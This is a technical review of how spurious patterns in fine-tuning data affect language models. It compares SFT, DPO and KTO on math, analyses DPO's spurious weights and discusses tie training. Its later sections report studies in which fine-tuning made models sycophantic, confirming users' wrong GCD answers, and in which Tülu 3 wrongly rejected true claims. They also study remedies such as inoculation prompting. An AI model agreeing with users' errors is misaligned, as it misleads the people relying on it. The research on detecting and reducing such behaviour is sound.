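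The total effect of the pattern is 5.5 points in the first case, 4.9 in the second and 10.9 in the third. If the effect has a threshold, a developer could solve the problem by cleaning the data until half of it is free of the pattern. If the loss comes early, the same cleaning would recover less than one point, and even the last 10% would be worth removing.

The models' scores before fine-tuning give a rough idea of what the missing 0% condition might look like. Lambert and colleagues measured the 8-billion-parameter Llama instruct model at 83.4% on GSM8K. On the restricted range, Shuieh and colleagues measured it after fine-tuning as follows:

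| Method | 10% share | 90% share |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 51.0% | 62.6% |
| KTO | 81.0% | 75.2% |
| DPO | 80.2% | 79.6% |

The prompts, the grading and perhaps the problems differed between the two studies, so a gap of a few points means little. But the SFT model scores more than 30 points below the original at the lower share and recovers part of that loss at the higher one. If the pattern were the main cause, the loss would be expected to grow with the share, so most of it probably comes from something else about the fine-tuning. Only a run with no spurious examples could confirm this. For DPO and KTO, any such loss is likely small, because the model is still within about 3 points of its original score at a 10% share.

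### The share and the number of counterexamples

The number of training examples that contradict the shortcut depends on the size of the dataset as well as the share of spurious examples. At a 90% share, a dataset of 7,500 problems, about the size of GSM8K's training set, has 750 problems without the pattern, while a dataset of 750 problems has only 75. A model could learn more from 750 counterexamples than from 75, even though the share is the same.

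Research on sentence pairs shows that a tiny share of counterexamples can be enough to weaken a pretrained model's reliance on a spurious pattern. Tu and colleagues studied a language inference dataset of 393,000 examples and found 727 (0.2%) in which every word of the second sentence appears in the first but the first doesn't imply the second. After fine-tuning on this dataset, the strongest pretrained model got 77.1% right on a test that McCoy and colleagues built to detect reliance on word overlap. A model without pretraining got 49.9%, no better than guessing.

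The accuracy of most pretrained models fell to near chance when Tu and colleagues removed training examples with high overlap but no implication, starting with the highest overlap. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop.

The number of counterexamples needed depends on the task. Tu and colleagues also studied a dataset of 364,000 question pairs in which two questions with the same words usually mean the same thing. Its 247 counterexamples helped very little, and no model got more than 43% right on a test made of such cases. One of its pairs asks what is classy if you're poor but trashy if you're rich, and then the same with "rich" and "poor" swapped. To find out whether these cases were harder to learn, they trained models on 11,990 examples from each of the two difficult tests. The models quickly reached 100% on the language inference cases but struggled to reach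 90% on the question pairs.

The number of passes through the training data also matters. Accuracy on ordinary language inference examples stopped improving after about three passes, but accuracy on the difficult ones kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned from the counterexamples. The math experiment used three passes for SFT and one each for DPO and KTO.

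Some examples that lack the pattern don't contradict it. An ordinary problem with the answer 41 contradicts the rule "answer with a number from 1 to 5". But if both solutions in a preference pair contain "the", the pair is not evidence against the rule "prefer the solution with 'the'", because both solutions satisfy it. A counterexample would have the word only in the rejected solution. Such pairs probably seldom occur by chance, since most English solutions contain the word. The 90% word-inclusion data may therefore contain far fewer counterexamples than the 90% restricted-range data.

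Researchers could separate the effect of the share of spurious examples from the effect of the number of counterexamples by changing one at a time. For example, they could train one model on 750 counterexamples and 6,750 spurious examples, and another on the same 750 counterexamples and only 750 spurious ones. This would lower the share from 90% to 50%. Both models should train for the same number of steps, so that less training doesn't explain the difference.

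### Finer sweeps on the Tülu 3 data

In one experiment with the training data for Tülu 3, Murray and colleagues studied the phrase "I hope it is correct", which appears in over 100,000 of the training examples and in 93% of the responses to math prompts with two numbered parts. They trained models on different amounts of this data, mixed with different amounts of the same kind of data with the phrase removed.

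Models that never saw the phrase in fine-tuning never produced it, so it didn't come from pretraining. In the mixtures, how often the models used it depended on the amounts of both kinds of data. Murray and colleagues conclude that a model learns a probability of adding the phrase rather than a rule to always or never add it. This is evidence that the effect changes gradually rather than at a threshold, at least for a harmless pattern. The phrase had no effect on accuracy, so the experiment can't show how often a model would follow a pattern that conflicts with correct arithmetic.

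The other sweep involved a harmful pattern. About 250 training examples ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the responses correctly reject the claim. Tülu 3 learned to reject true claims in the same form. Asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it could reply that Franklin did not invent it.

This pattern weakened when Murray and colleagues used fewer of these rejections or added more questions about real inventions with normal answers. In every case, the models still rejected over 90% of the false claims, so they kept the behavior the data was meant to teach.

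The 250 examples are about 0.03% of the 940,000 in the full dataset. They had a strong effect because they made up much of the data on one narrow kind of question. Similarly, 220 examples about who made Tülu 3 were enough to make it sometimes claim that its developer, Ai2, had also made other companies' models. The share within a group of similar examples can therefore matter much more than the share in the whole dataset.

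In the math experiment, the narrower shortcut is to answer with a number from 1 to 5 only after an instruction to divide. The training data might contain no counterexamples to this shortcut at either share of spurious examples. The 10% condition would then differ from the other condition in how often the model practiced the shortcut, but not in how reliable the shortcut was.

Other training data can also strengthen a habit. The 250 rejections belong to a set of about 11,000 examples that teach Tülu 3 to push back against users. When Murray and colleagues left out the rest of that set, the models rejected fewer true claims overall.

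Removing the training examples behind a behavior doesn't always remove the behavior. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, looked for the training examples behind its unwanted behaviors, and filtered them out. Apart from refusals, most of the behaviors remained. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned these behaviors as parts of assistant personas before this stage, and that fine-tuning only brought them out. A model might likewise have some preference for small numbers before it sees any altered math problems. Shortcut use would then be above zero even at a 0% share, and the sweep would have to measure the increase from that baseline.

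### Patterns that are easier to learn than the task

The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends on whether the spurious pattern is easier to pick up than the core feature. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, tested this with GPT-2, a small early language model. The model continued the opening of a film review and received a reward for positive text if the prompt contained a "target" feature, and for negative text if it did not. A spurious cue appeared alongside the target, and the researchers varied the percentage of training prompts that were counterexamples, meaning that they had the cue but not the target.

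They measured how easy each feature was to detect by its minimum description length (MDL). To calculate it, they trained a small classifier to detect the feature from the model's internal representations and counted the bits needed to transmit the classifier and the correct labels. An easy feature needs few bits. The relative ease of the target is

MDL(spurious cue) / MDL(target)

A value above 1 means that the target is easier to detect than the cue. For four of the tasks, the table shows the share of counterexamples the model needed to earn a high reward on prompts that contained only the cue.

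| Target feature | Spurious cue | Relative ease of target | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The symbol "$" | The symbol "#" | 1.58 | None |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | The word "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| A high rating out of 10 | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| An even number of spaces | A dash | 0.19 | 50% |

When the target was easier to detect than the cue, the model used the target, even though the cue was just as reliable in training. As the target became harder to detect, the model needed more evidence against the cue before it used the target instead.

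Adding counterexamples also had a drawback. In the task about spaces, when half of the prompts contained only the dash, the model stopped using the shortcut but did not learn the task. A quarter of the prompts contained both features and a quarter contained neither, so the target was present in only 25% of them, and a model could be right on the other 75% by always writing negative text. The reward on prompts with both features dropped sharply, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to behave as if the target were never there.

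*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) found a related trade-off in models that answer questions about images. The researchers raised the share of fine-tuning examples with spurious cues from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. The cues in these examples seem to have been misleading, so the examples worked like counterexamples. As their share rose, the models did better on new examples of this kind and worse on ordinary ones.

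Cruz and colleagues also found that the effect depended on how easy the target feature was to detect relative to the spurious cue. They trained a tiny model from scratch on strings of digits. It had to write an increasing sequence if the prompt contained the target feature and a decreasing one otherwise, and the spurious cue was the digit 2. When the target was the digit 1, which is just as easy to detect, 10% counterexamples were enough for the model to earn over 90% of the maximum reward. When the target was that the first and last digits matched, the model needed many more. The work covers only small models and one cue at a time, and the researchers left out runs that failed to produce a good model. The percentages are therefore unlikely to apply to Llama, but the dependence on relative ease might.

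Researchers have also tried to assign each feature a single number, its "feature strength", that describes how easily a model learns it. Suppose a classifier trains only on Spanish code and English prose. It could learn to tell the languages apart, or to tell code from prose. Testing it on English code shows which rule it learned, because the two rules give different labels. In experiments with a small Qwen model, the classifier usually used the feature with the higher strength, and the difference between the two strengths predicted how firmly it did so. Language was among the strongest features, and whether a passage contained lies was among the weakest. When two features had similar strengths, training again on the same data sometimes changed which one the classifier used.

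In the same experiments, the effect of counterexamples depended on their number rather than their share. If this also holds for math, 750 ordinary problems would protect a model about equally well in a dataset of 1,500 and in one of 7,500.

The Llama instruct models could already do the arithmetic easily, so a few hundred ordinary problems may have been enough to keep them calculating. A model that can rarely solve its training problems, such as a small base model on competition math, would benefit much less from correct reasoning, so the same number of counterexamples might not be enough.

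## Why supervised and preference training respond differently

Shuieh and colleagues suggest that preference training suits math because it separates correct from incorrect reasoning steps more sharply, while SFT is more susceptible to token patterns. DPO and KTO scored far higher than SFT on their math tests. But the three methods also learn from different parts of the data, and the SFT runs were longer and used larger update steps. These differences explain the scores at least as well.

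### Where a pattern enters each loss

The loss is the number that training reduces. In SFT, it is a sum over every token of the training solution:

*L*<sub>SFT</sub> = -Σ log *P*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>)

*P*(*y*<sub>*t*</sub>) is the probability the model gives to a token after reading the problem and the earlier tokens. A token that the model already expects adds almost nothing to the loss. In the baseball card problem, the words "Dividing 20 by 20.0 gives us" make the next number easy to predict. If the model gives that number a probability of 99%, it adds 0.01. If the model expects a different opening and gives the solution's actual first word a probability of only 5%, that word adds 3.0. For a model that can already do the arithmetic, SFT therefore mostly changes the wording.

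A restricted answer range affects the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss only through the final number, which is easy to predict. When the spurious pattern is the inclusion of a particular word, that word is one of the tokens SFT trains on, so SFT makes it more likely.

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training. For a response *y*, let

*r*(*y*) = log(π(*y*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*))

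where π is the probability of the whole response under the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> is its probability under the copy. The loss for a pair is

*L*<sub>DPO</sub> = -log σ(β[*r*(chosen) - *r*(rejected)])

The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>-*z*</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The number inside σ is the margin, and β controls how strongly training holds the model near the copy. The margin starts at 0, which gives each pair a weight of 0.5 in the update. The weight falls to 0.02 at a margin of 4 and rises to 0.98 at -4. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting can make the model degenerate.

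When both responses in a pair open with the same words, that opening cancels out of the DPO loss, so DPO learns from the text after they diverge. In the word-inclusion setting, the responses in every spurious pair differ in whether they contain the word. In the restricted-range setting, DPO can learn to prefer small numbers only if the rejected answers tend to fall outside the range.

KTO uses the same *r*(*y*) but compares each response with a reference point *z* instead of with another response. With equal weight on good and bad examples, as in the experiment, the losses are

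good response: 1 - σ(β[*r*(*y*) - *z*])

bad response: 1 - σ(β[*z* - *r*(*y*)])

The reference point *z* measures how far the model has moved overall from the copy. Ethayarajh and colleagues included it to discourage blunt changes, since a general drift raises *z* along with *r* and brings no progress. They estimate *z* by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts and averaging *r*. A spurious word might get past this check because, if the model comes to favor the word, *r* rises for good responses and falls for bad ones, and the average may barely move.

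KTO's updates are largest when *r*(*y*) is near *z* and shrink to 7% of that size when β[*r*(*y*) - *z*] reaches 4 or -4. A mislabeled example that DPO would keep fitting can therefore have little effect under KTO, but so can a hard example that the model should learn from.

### How DPO learns a spurious feature

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, worked out when DPO puts weight on a spurious pattern. They represent each response as a list of numbers for its core and spurious features. In their simplified model, the log-probability of a response is a weighted sum of these numbers plus a constant for each prompt, and training can change only the weights.

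Let Δ be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one, and let θ be the change in the weights since the start of training. The DPO loss becomes

-log σ(βθ · Δ)

This is logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. Here it predicts which response was chosen, so a feature can gain weight simply because it helps predict the choice.

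At the start, every pair has a weight of 0.5, and the first step moves the weights in the direction

(β/2)μ

where μ is the average of Δ over all pairs. Suppose the chosen response alone contains the word in 10% of pairs, and the two responses don't differ in this respect in the others. The average difference is then 0.1, so the model starts to favor the word with the very first step.

Later steps could undo this. To find where training settles, Moya and colleagues replace the curve σ with a straight line, which is accurate as long as margins stay well below 1. The weights then settle where

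Σθ = (2/β)μ

Here Σ is a matrix of average products of feature differences, which shows how much each feature differs within pairs and which features differ together. Solving the equation gives two sources of spurious weight, mean bias and leakage. Mean bias occurs when a spurious feature is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. Leakage occurs when differences in the spurious feature go along with differences in a core feature, and some of the core feature's weight ends up on the spurious one. Leakage can happen even if the spurious feature is equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

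More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the solution that best fits that data includes the spurious weight. Moya and colleagues split the model's shortfall after training into two parts. The estimation error shrinks toward zero as the number of pairs grows, but the part caused by the difference between the training data and the new data stays the same. In their experiment with a small neural network, accuracy on pairs with the spurious correlation reversed stayed near 25% as the training set grew.

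By this account, doubling a dataset in which 90% of the examples are spurious doesn't help if the share stays at 90%. Adding only ordinary pairs would help, because it lowers the share. The spurious weight does harm only if the correlation weakens or reverses after training.

### A worked example with two features

The following calculation uses the paper's formula but is not from the paper. Each pair contains one correct and one incorrect math solution. Labelers choose the correct one in 80% of pairs, so the core difference is +1 in those pairs and -1 in the rest. Independently of this, in a share *p* of pairs, an irrelevant word appears only in the chosen solution. In the other pairs, the word appears in both solutions or neither.

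The average core difference is 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6, and the average pattern difference is *p*. The average of their product is 0.6*p*. With weights in units of 2/β, the equations are

core + 0.6*p* × pattern = 0.6

0.6*p* × core + *p* × pattern = *p*

and the solution is

core = 0.6(1 - *p*) / (1 - 0.36*p*)

pattern = 0.64 / (1 - 0.36*p*)

| Share *p* | Core weight | Pattern weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.66 |
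| 50% | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.95 |

Even at a 10% share, the model gives the pattern more weight than correctness, so it would rank a wrong solution containing the word above a correct one without it. Raising the share to 90% nearly eliminates the weight on correctness.

The result depends on labeling errors. If the labels are always right, the core difference is +1 in every pair, and the equations give a core weight of 1 and a pattern weight of 0 for any share below 100%. Mean bias and leakage are both present but cancel out. Fitting the pairs without the word requires a core weight of 1, which also predicts the choice in the pairs with the word. When 20% of the labels are wrong, the word helps predict choices that can't be predicted from correctness alone.

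These margins are too large for the straight-line approximation. A margin is twice the sum of the weights that apply, so at a 10% share, a correctly labeled pair with the word has a margin of 2 × (0.56 + 0.66) = 2.4. This pair's true weight in the update is +0.1, but the approximation gives it -0.1, which would push the model to unlearn the right choice.

With the exact loss and 20% labeling errors, the pattern weight grows without limit, because the rejected solution is never the only one with the word and raising the weight therefore always reduces the loss. The pairs with the word gradually stop contributing to the updates, and the remaining pairs determine the core weight. It ends at the value where a core difference of +1 gives a margin of log 4 ≈ 1.4 and a probability of 80%, which matches the labels. This happens whenever fewer than 100% of the pairs have the word, so the core weight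 doesn't collapse in the end, although the pattern still outweighs it. If 90% of the pairs have the word, most of the late learning about correctness has to come from the other 10%.

With error-free labels and the exact loss, the pattern weight stays positive, since the first step raises it and no pair lowers it. But the core weight stays larger, because every pair raises it, while only the pairs with the word raise the pattern weight. So a model trained this way would not prefer a wrong solution with the word to a correct one without it.

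GSM8K has reference answers, so preference pairs built from it should contain few labeling errors. The example therefore fits the tiny effects of word inclusion on DPO. However, it assumes that the word and correctness are equally easy to detect. A model can detect "the" much more easily than a subtraction error, so early in training it could rely more on the word than on correctness. The example also concerns how a model ranks two solutions, while Shuieh and colleagues tested the solutions that models write.

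### Why SFT scored so low on math

Token patterns can't explain the low SFT scores, because they would leave SFT close to the other methods at a 10% share and further behind at 90%. SFT's average was already 22 to 26 points lower than theirs at 10%, and SFT's average rose at 90%, clearly so for the restricted range. Comparing responses in pairs can't explain the advantage of preference training either, because KTO scores responses one at a time and did at least as well as DPO at 10%.

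The scores of unmodified models also suggest that SFT itself caused most of the drop in scores. After SFT on the restricted range at a 10% share, the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models both scored about 32 points below the 83.4% and 93.7% that Lambert and colleagues measured for the unmodified versions. After DPO, they scored 3 and 7 points below those baselines. Baselines vary with the model version and the test setup, and *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) gives 79.3% for an unmodified Llama model, but a difference of a few points would not explain a gap of about 30.

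One obvious possible explanation is that SFT got more training. Shuieh and colleagues gave it three passes through the data instead of one, and a higher learning rate of 0.00002, compared with 0.000003 for DPO and 0.000005 for KTO. These rates are for the Adam optimizer, which rescales each update, so the learning rate largely determines how far the parameters move per step. Multiplying it by the number of passes gives a crude measure of how far training could move the model. For SFT, this is 20 times as high as for DPO and 12 times as high as for KTO, or 6 times if each pair counts as two KTO examples.

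The effects of the spurious patterns follow the same order. Raising the share changed the average most for SFT, then KTO, then DPO, both on the restricted range and on the document questions with late answers or "no answer". The apparent differences in robustness could therefore come partly from the training settings.

But heavy training doesn't always reduce math accuracy. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned pretrained models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. They used a higher learning rate of 0.00005, made eight passes through 20,480 math problems, and compared training on different solutions to the same problems. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500.

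| Model | Before SFT | Short human solutions | Short model-written solutions | Long model-written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 74.8% | 82.4% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.8% | 72.5% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | 53.7% | 45.7% | 57.9% | 80.3% |

The human solutions varied in quality and sometimes skipped steps. Training on them made all three models worse, even though nobody had planted a pattern in them. Training on a stronger model's checked solutions to the same problems, with the same settings, improved all three.

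Repeated passes through the same problems weren't harmful in themselves. When Ren and colleagues held the number of training steps fixed, eight passes through about 2,500 problems gave 61.7% on the AIME 2024 competition, while one pass through about 20,000 gave 48.0%. Clear signs of overfitting appeared mainly when they doubled the learning rate, kept it constant and trained for 16 passes.

They also found that results can be misleading if training stops early. On many tests, accuracy fell at first, then recovered and rose above its starting point. Their full run had 640 steps. Shuieh and colleagues used a batch size of 512, so if their datasets had about 7,500 examples, SFT ran for only about 44 steps and might have ended during such a dip. This explanation is uncertain because the dip in math was brief and didn't occur in every setting. With the short human solutions, accuracy recovered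 little or not at all.

Other experiments also suggest that the drop comes from the solutions used for training. In *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), five models scored roughly 5 to 13 points lower on GSM8K after training on human-written solutions than after training on concise solutions they had generated themselves. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model scored about 80% on GSM8K after SFT on 1,000 solutions written by other language models. SFT on math therefore doesn't have to lower an instruct model's score by 30 points, although this training set was much smaller.

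The same experiments include a much larger drop in accuracy. After SFT on 1,000 reference answers from DROP, a reading test whose answers are a few words long, Llama 3 solved 14.4% of GSM8K problems. A Qwen model trained the same way solved 78.8%. Llama had probably learned to answer without writing out the steps. A learned style of answering can thus suppress math ability even when the training data contains no math solutions.

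Training a model on its own solutions is only a partial remedy. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) reports better results from SFT data that resembles what the model would write. But performance dropped sharply when the solutions came from a fine-tuned copy of the same model.

Shuieh and colleagues print one chosen solution, a short paragraph that includes every calculation. It is better than the worst human solutions Ren and colleagues describe, but an instruct model would often write more. Fuller solutions to the altered problems could also explain the rise at a 90% share. How the models presented their answers might matter too, since they were graded by a fixed rule.

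The most plausible explanation is that SFT took large steps toward solutions in an unfamiliar style. Neither the large steps nor the unfamiliar style seems to be enough alone. Ren and colleagues trained harder and saw large gains with good solutions, while human-written math solutions in other studies lowered scores by well under 30 points. Researchers could test the two factors separately by repeating SFT once with DPO's learning rate and a single pass over the data, and once with correct solutions written by the model itself.

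### Whether preference training is more robust

Training methods can produce very different math scores even when no spurious pattern has been planted in the data. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general preference data and tested it on GSM8K. It scored 39.0% after SFT alone, 40.0% after SFT and DPO, and 53.5% after SFT and KTO. A higher math score after preference training is therefore not evidence that the method kept the model from learning a shortcut.

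The DPO models of Shuieh and colleagues may have been steady because they changed so little. On document questions, the DPO averages at a 10% share were between 30.5% and 31.1% for all four datasets, even though the datasets taught quite different habits. The KTO averages were just as close together. Models that started out the same and barely changed would get such similar scores. The SFT averages ranged from 39.9% to 46.6%, and they may have been higher because SFT taught the models to answer in the way the test expected. This would explain why SFT helped with document questions and hurt on math without assuming that either kind of training is better at resisting patterns. The models' scores on the document questions before fine-tuning would help to check this.

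DPO can also fail to improve math when the data contains a strong stylistic cue. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied a cheap way to make preference pairs, in which a larger model writes every chosen response and a smaller one every rejected response. If the larger model uses some feature of style with probability *p*<sub>c</sub> and the smaller one with probability *p*<sub>r</sub>, this feature alone identifies the chosen response with an accuracy of

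1/2 + |*p*<sub>c</sub> - *p*<sub>r</sub>| / 2

If the larger model uses a feature in 90% of responses and the smaller model uses it in 20%, the accuracy is 85%. In the spurious pairs of the word-inclusion data, these probabilities are 1 and 0, so the accuracy is 100%.

On GSM8K problems, the researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize the chosen response from formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, without using its length. The classifier scored a chosen response higher than a rejected one 83% of the time for one pair of models and 100% for another, compared with 50% for guessing.

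DPO brought little benefit when the data came from a single pair of models, one larger than the other. A 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that started at 51.9% on GSM8K gained 6.3 points from data that many models generated and a language model judged, but an average of 0.5 points from single-pair data. Training on single-pair data made models about 27 percentage points more accurate at ranking those responses, but no better on the benchmarks. They had apparently learned to recognize the larger model's style.

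Curci and colleagues did not remove the stylistic cues and train again, so they haven't shown that the cues caused the poor results. They did draw responses from nine models without a judge, which should make each cue less reliable, and the average result improved for three of four trained models. The main harm linked to the cues was that models failed to improve. If a model was already good at math, this could easily fail to show up in a comparison between 10% and 90% spurious data.

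### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose using ties to reduce the weight a model gives to spurious features. A tie is a pair of equally good responses that differ in those features. The developer tosses a coin to decide which response in each pair to label as chosen, mixes the pairs into the ordinary data, and trains with the usual DPO loss.

For word inclusion, a tie could be two correct solutions to the baker problem. Both end with 18, but one starts with "The trays" and the other with "Six trays". Since each is chosen half of the time, a preference for "the" makes the model confidently wrong on half of the ties. The model can avoid this only by giving the word less weight. The ties don't weaken the preference for correct arithmetic, because the arithmetic is correct in both solutions.

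In the two-feature example with 20% labeling errors and a 90% share, the pattern weight falls from 0.95 to 0.61 and the core weight rises from 0.09 to 0.27 when ties make up a quarter of the dataset. When ties make up half, the pattern weight is 0.36 and the core weight is 0.41, so the model relies more on correctness than on the word. With the exact loss, ties also stop the pattern weight from growing without limit.

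A restricted answer range is harder to address with ties. Two correct solutions to the same problem have the same answer, so they can't differ in whether it lies between 1 and 5. The developer could instead tie two wrong answers to the baker problem, such as 4 and 28, if both seem equally bad. A more direct approach is to add an ordinary pair in which 18 is chosen and 4 is rejected.

The general result depends on how much the spurious features differ within the ties. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the mixture, λ the average squared difference in a spurious feature in those pairs, and *s* the same quantity in the ties. If these values are the same for all spurious features, the ties reduce the overall spurious weight to at most

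αλ / (αλ + (1 - α)*s*)

of its original size. With α = 0.75 and *s* five times as large as λ, this is 37.5%. Ties that barely differ in the pattern do little.

In the neural network experiment, making ties a quarter of the data raised accuracy on reversed patterns from about 25% to about 70%. Moya and colleagues also trained a language model to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which was better, but irrelevant details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, correlated with quality in the training data. They then tested the model with this correlation intact, removed and reversed.

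| Training | Intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| DPO with ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The ties recovered most of the lost accuracy in the reversed test and just under half of it in the test without the correlation, and they didn't lower accuracy on the original kind of data. The options in each tie were only approximately equal in quality, so the method doesn't require perfect ties. But the task was choosing between two hotels, and the researchers knew which details were irrelevant, so the result doesn't show how well ties would work for long math solutions.

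Good ties take effort to make, and some are much more useful than others. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, calculated what each tie contributes. If *m* is the model's margin between the two responses and *d* is the difference in their spurious features, the average gradient of the tie's loss is

(β/2) tanh(*m*/2) *d*

When the model already prefers neither response, *m* is 0 and the tie has no effect. The researchers therefore first train a model on the ordinary pairs, measure its margin on every tie, and keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. They then train a new model on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties. Measuring the margins only requires running the trained and original models on both responses, without calculating gradients.

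A large margin is an imperfect guide to a tie's effect, because several spurious features can interact and an individual tie can even increase the model's overall reliance on them. Another method needs more computation and predicts each tie's effect from gradients and the curvature of the loss. In the simplified log-linear setting, it correctly predicted whether a tie would raise or lower the model's overall reliance on spurious features in 99.8% of cases.

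The method that needs fewer resources worked about as well or better in tests with a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 instruct model. On reversed hotel data, accuracy was 92.1% with 500 selected ties and 74.6% with 500 random ones. Even 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones on the hotel task. In another task, the model had to prefer the safe response to a prompt, and the safe response usually contained more emojis in training. When the emoji pattern was reversed, accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones.

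Both tasks began with an existing set of ties, and the researchers could create them by swapping hotel details or deleting emojis. A developer could create similar ties for word inclusion by rewriting correct solutions without the word and checking that the calculations stay the same. This would be harder for a cue such as the choice between algebra and step-by-step arithmetic, because changing the method also changes the reasoning the model needs to learn.

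## Patterns in the question: formatting, a user's answer and irrelevant tags

A restricted answer range and an irrelevant word are patterns in the solutions a model trains on. In four other experiments with math problems, the pattern is in the prompt: a user's proposed answer, LaTeX formatting, a tag that suggests web search, or an opinion about whether a solution is right. None of these changes the correct answer, so researchers can give a model the same problem with and without the pattern. The effects were often much larger than those Shuieh and colleagues found on math.

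### A user who is always right

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) produced it in Gemma 2B, a small instruct model from Google, by fine-tuning the model on math problems. The problems were about the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest whole number that divides two others. In some examples, the user asks for the GCD. In the rest, the user proposes an answer and asks whether it is right. The proposed answer is always right, so the training data contains no example of sycophancy.

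In one such example, the user thinks that the GCD of 192 and 160 is 32. The training response praises the user's reasoning and then checks the answer with the Euclidean algorithm, which divides repeatedly and keeps the remainder:

192 = 160 × 1 + 32

160 = 32 × 5 + 0

The last remainder before 0 is 32, so the user is right. The calculation in this response is correct, but it comes after the praise, which a model can learn to write without calculating anything.

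Now suppose that a user proposes 8 as the GCD of 48 and 18. The algorithm gives

48 = 18 × 2 + 12

18 = 12 × 1 + 6

12 = 6 × 2 + 0

so the answer is 6. A model that opens with praise has endorsed the wrong answer before the first division. It then has to contradict itself or get the steps wrong.

Fine-tuning made Gemma better at GCD problems and at finding remainders, which the algorithm requires. It also made the model confirm more wrong answers about GCDs, other math, capital cities and medical advice, with larger increases in math than in capitals or medicine. Azarbal and colleagues counted a confirmation as sycophantic only if the model answered correctly when asked directly. This criterion nearly matches the definition of displacement, since the model could give the right answer but agreed with the user instead. The size of the effect is uncertain because results varied widely between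 training runs.

Adding counterexamples in which the assistant corrects a user reduced sycophancy on GCD problems only when the corrections were about GCDs. Corrections about more distant subjects, such as capital cities, did not reduce it. Counterexamples may therefore need to resemble the problems on which they are meant to reduce sycophancy.

Another possible remedy is consistency training, which trains a model to agree with itself across different prompts or samples. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tried seven versions of it on larger models that had learned sycophancy from GCD data. Only 25% of 174 runs reduced the sycophancy. In one version, the model answered a plain question and was then trained to give the same response when a user proposed a wrong answer. Even this version raised sycophancy by an average of 10 points, although the increase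 could be due to chance. Africa and Mani suggest that the models were already so sycophantic that their own responses made poor training targets. Among the Llama 3.1 models, the increase averaged 19.8 points for base models and was close to zero for instruct models.

### Inoculation prompting

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, kept the flawed training responses and changed the prompts. In inoculation prompting, the developer tells the model in the training prompts to show the unwanted behavior, then leaves that instruction out after training. For the GCD data, the instruction might be "Behave as if the above solution is correct." The model can then produce the agreeable response by following the instruction, so training is less likely to make it agreeable in general.

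Wichers and colleagues sketch this in a formula. When the model trains with the instruction, its behavior without the instruction changes by

*k*(*T*\* - *T*<sub>s</sub>)

Here *T*\* is the level of the unwanted trait that training pushes toward, *T*<sub>s</sub> is the original model's level when given the instruction, and *k* is the share of the change that carries over to ordinary prompts. Suppose training pushes agreement toward 100 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the original model is at 20. Ordinary training raises it by 80. If the instruction alone brings the original model to 90, training adds only 10, and with *k* = 1 the model ends at 30 on ordinary prompts.

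In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, *k* was usually close to 1. The formula also predicts when the method will fail. Asking for playful responses kept the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy, because playful responses tend to be empathetic. A good instruction for the GCD data should therefore make the original model more agreeable without making it better at math.

Wichers and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on 1,000 greatest common divisor (GCD) problems in which the user's proposed answer was always correct. Most instructions stating or implying during training that the user was right reduced sycophancy, usually with a small drop in GCD accuracy. When the model was trained without such instructions, warning it at test time that the user might be wrong reduced sycophancy only slightly.

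The exact wording mattered a lot. Replacing "Behave" with "Respond" in the instruction quoted earlier made it much less effective. Telling the model to say that the user was right also worked poorly. Instructions to praise the user made the trained model praise users less, but it still agreed with their wrong answers.

Developers can screen instructions by checking how sycophantic they make the original model. Every instruction that didn't make it more sycophantic failed as an inoculation prompt. But three that made it very sycophantic also worked poorly, and the correlation between how sycophantic an instruction made the model and how well it worked was only 0.57.

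The changed prompt itself may explain part of the gain, because the model trains with an instruction and is tested without it, and any fixed text in the training prompts can become a cue that the new behavior depends on. Unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" did little to reduce sycophancy, so a change of prompt alone doesn't explain the GCD result. In some other settings, however, irrelevant prompts do suppress learned habits, and inoculation prompts also suppress habits that the developer wants to keep. Rewording the instruction in thousands of ways can restore the wanted habit, but often restores some of the unwanted one too.

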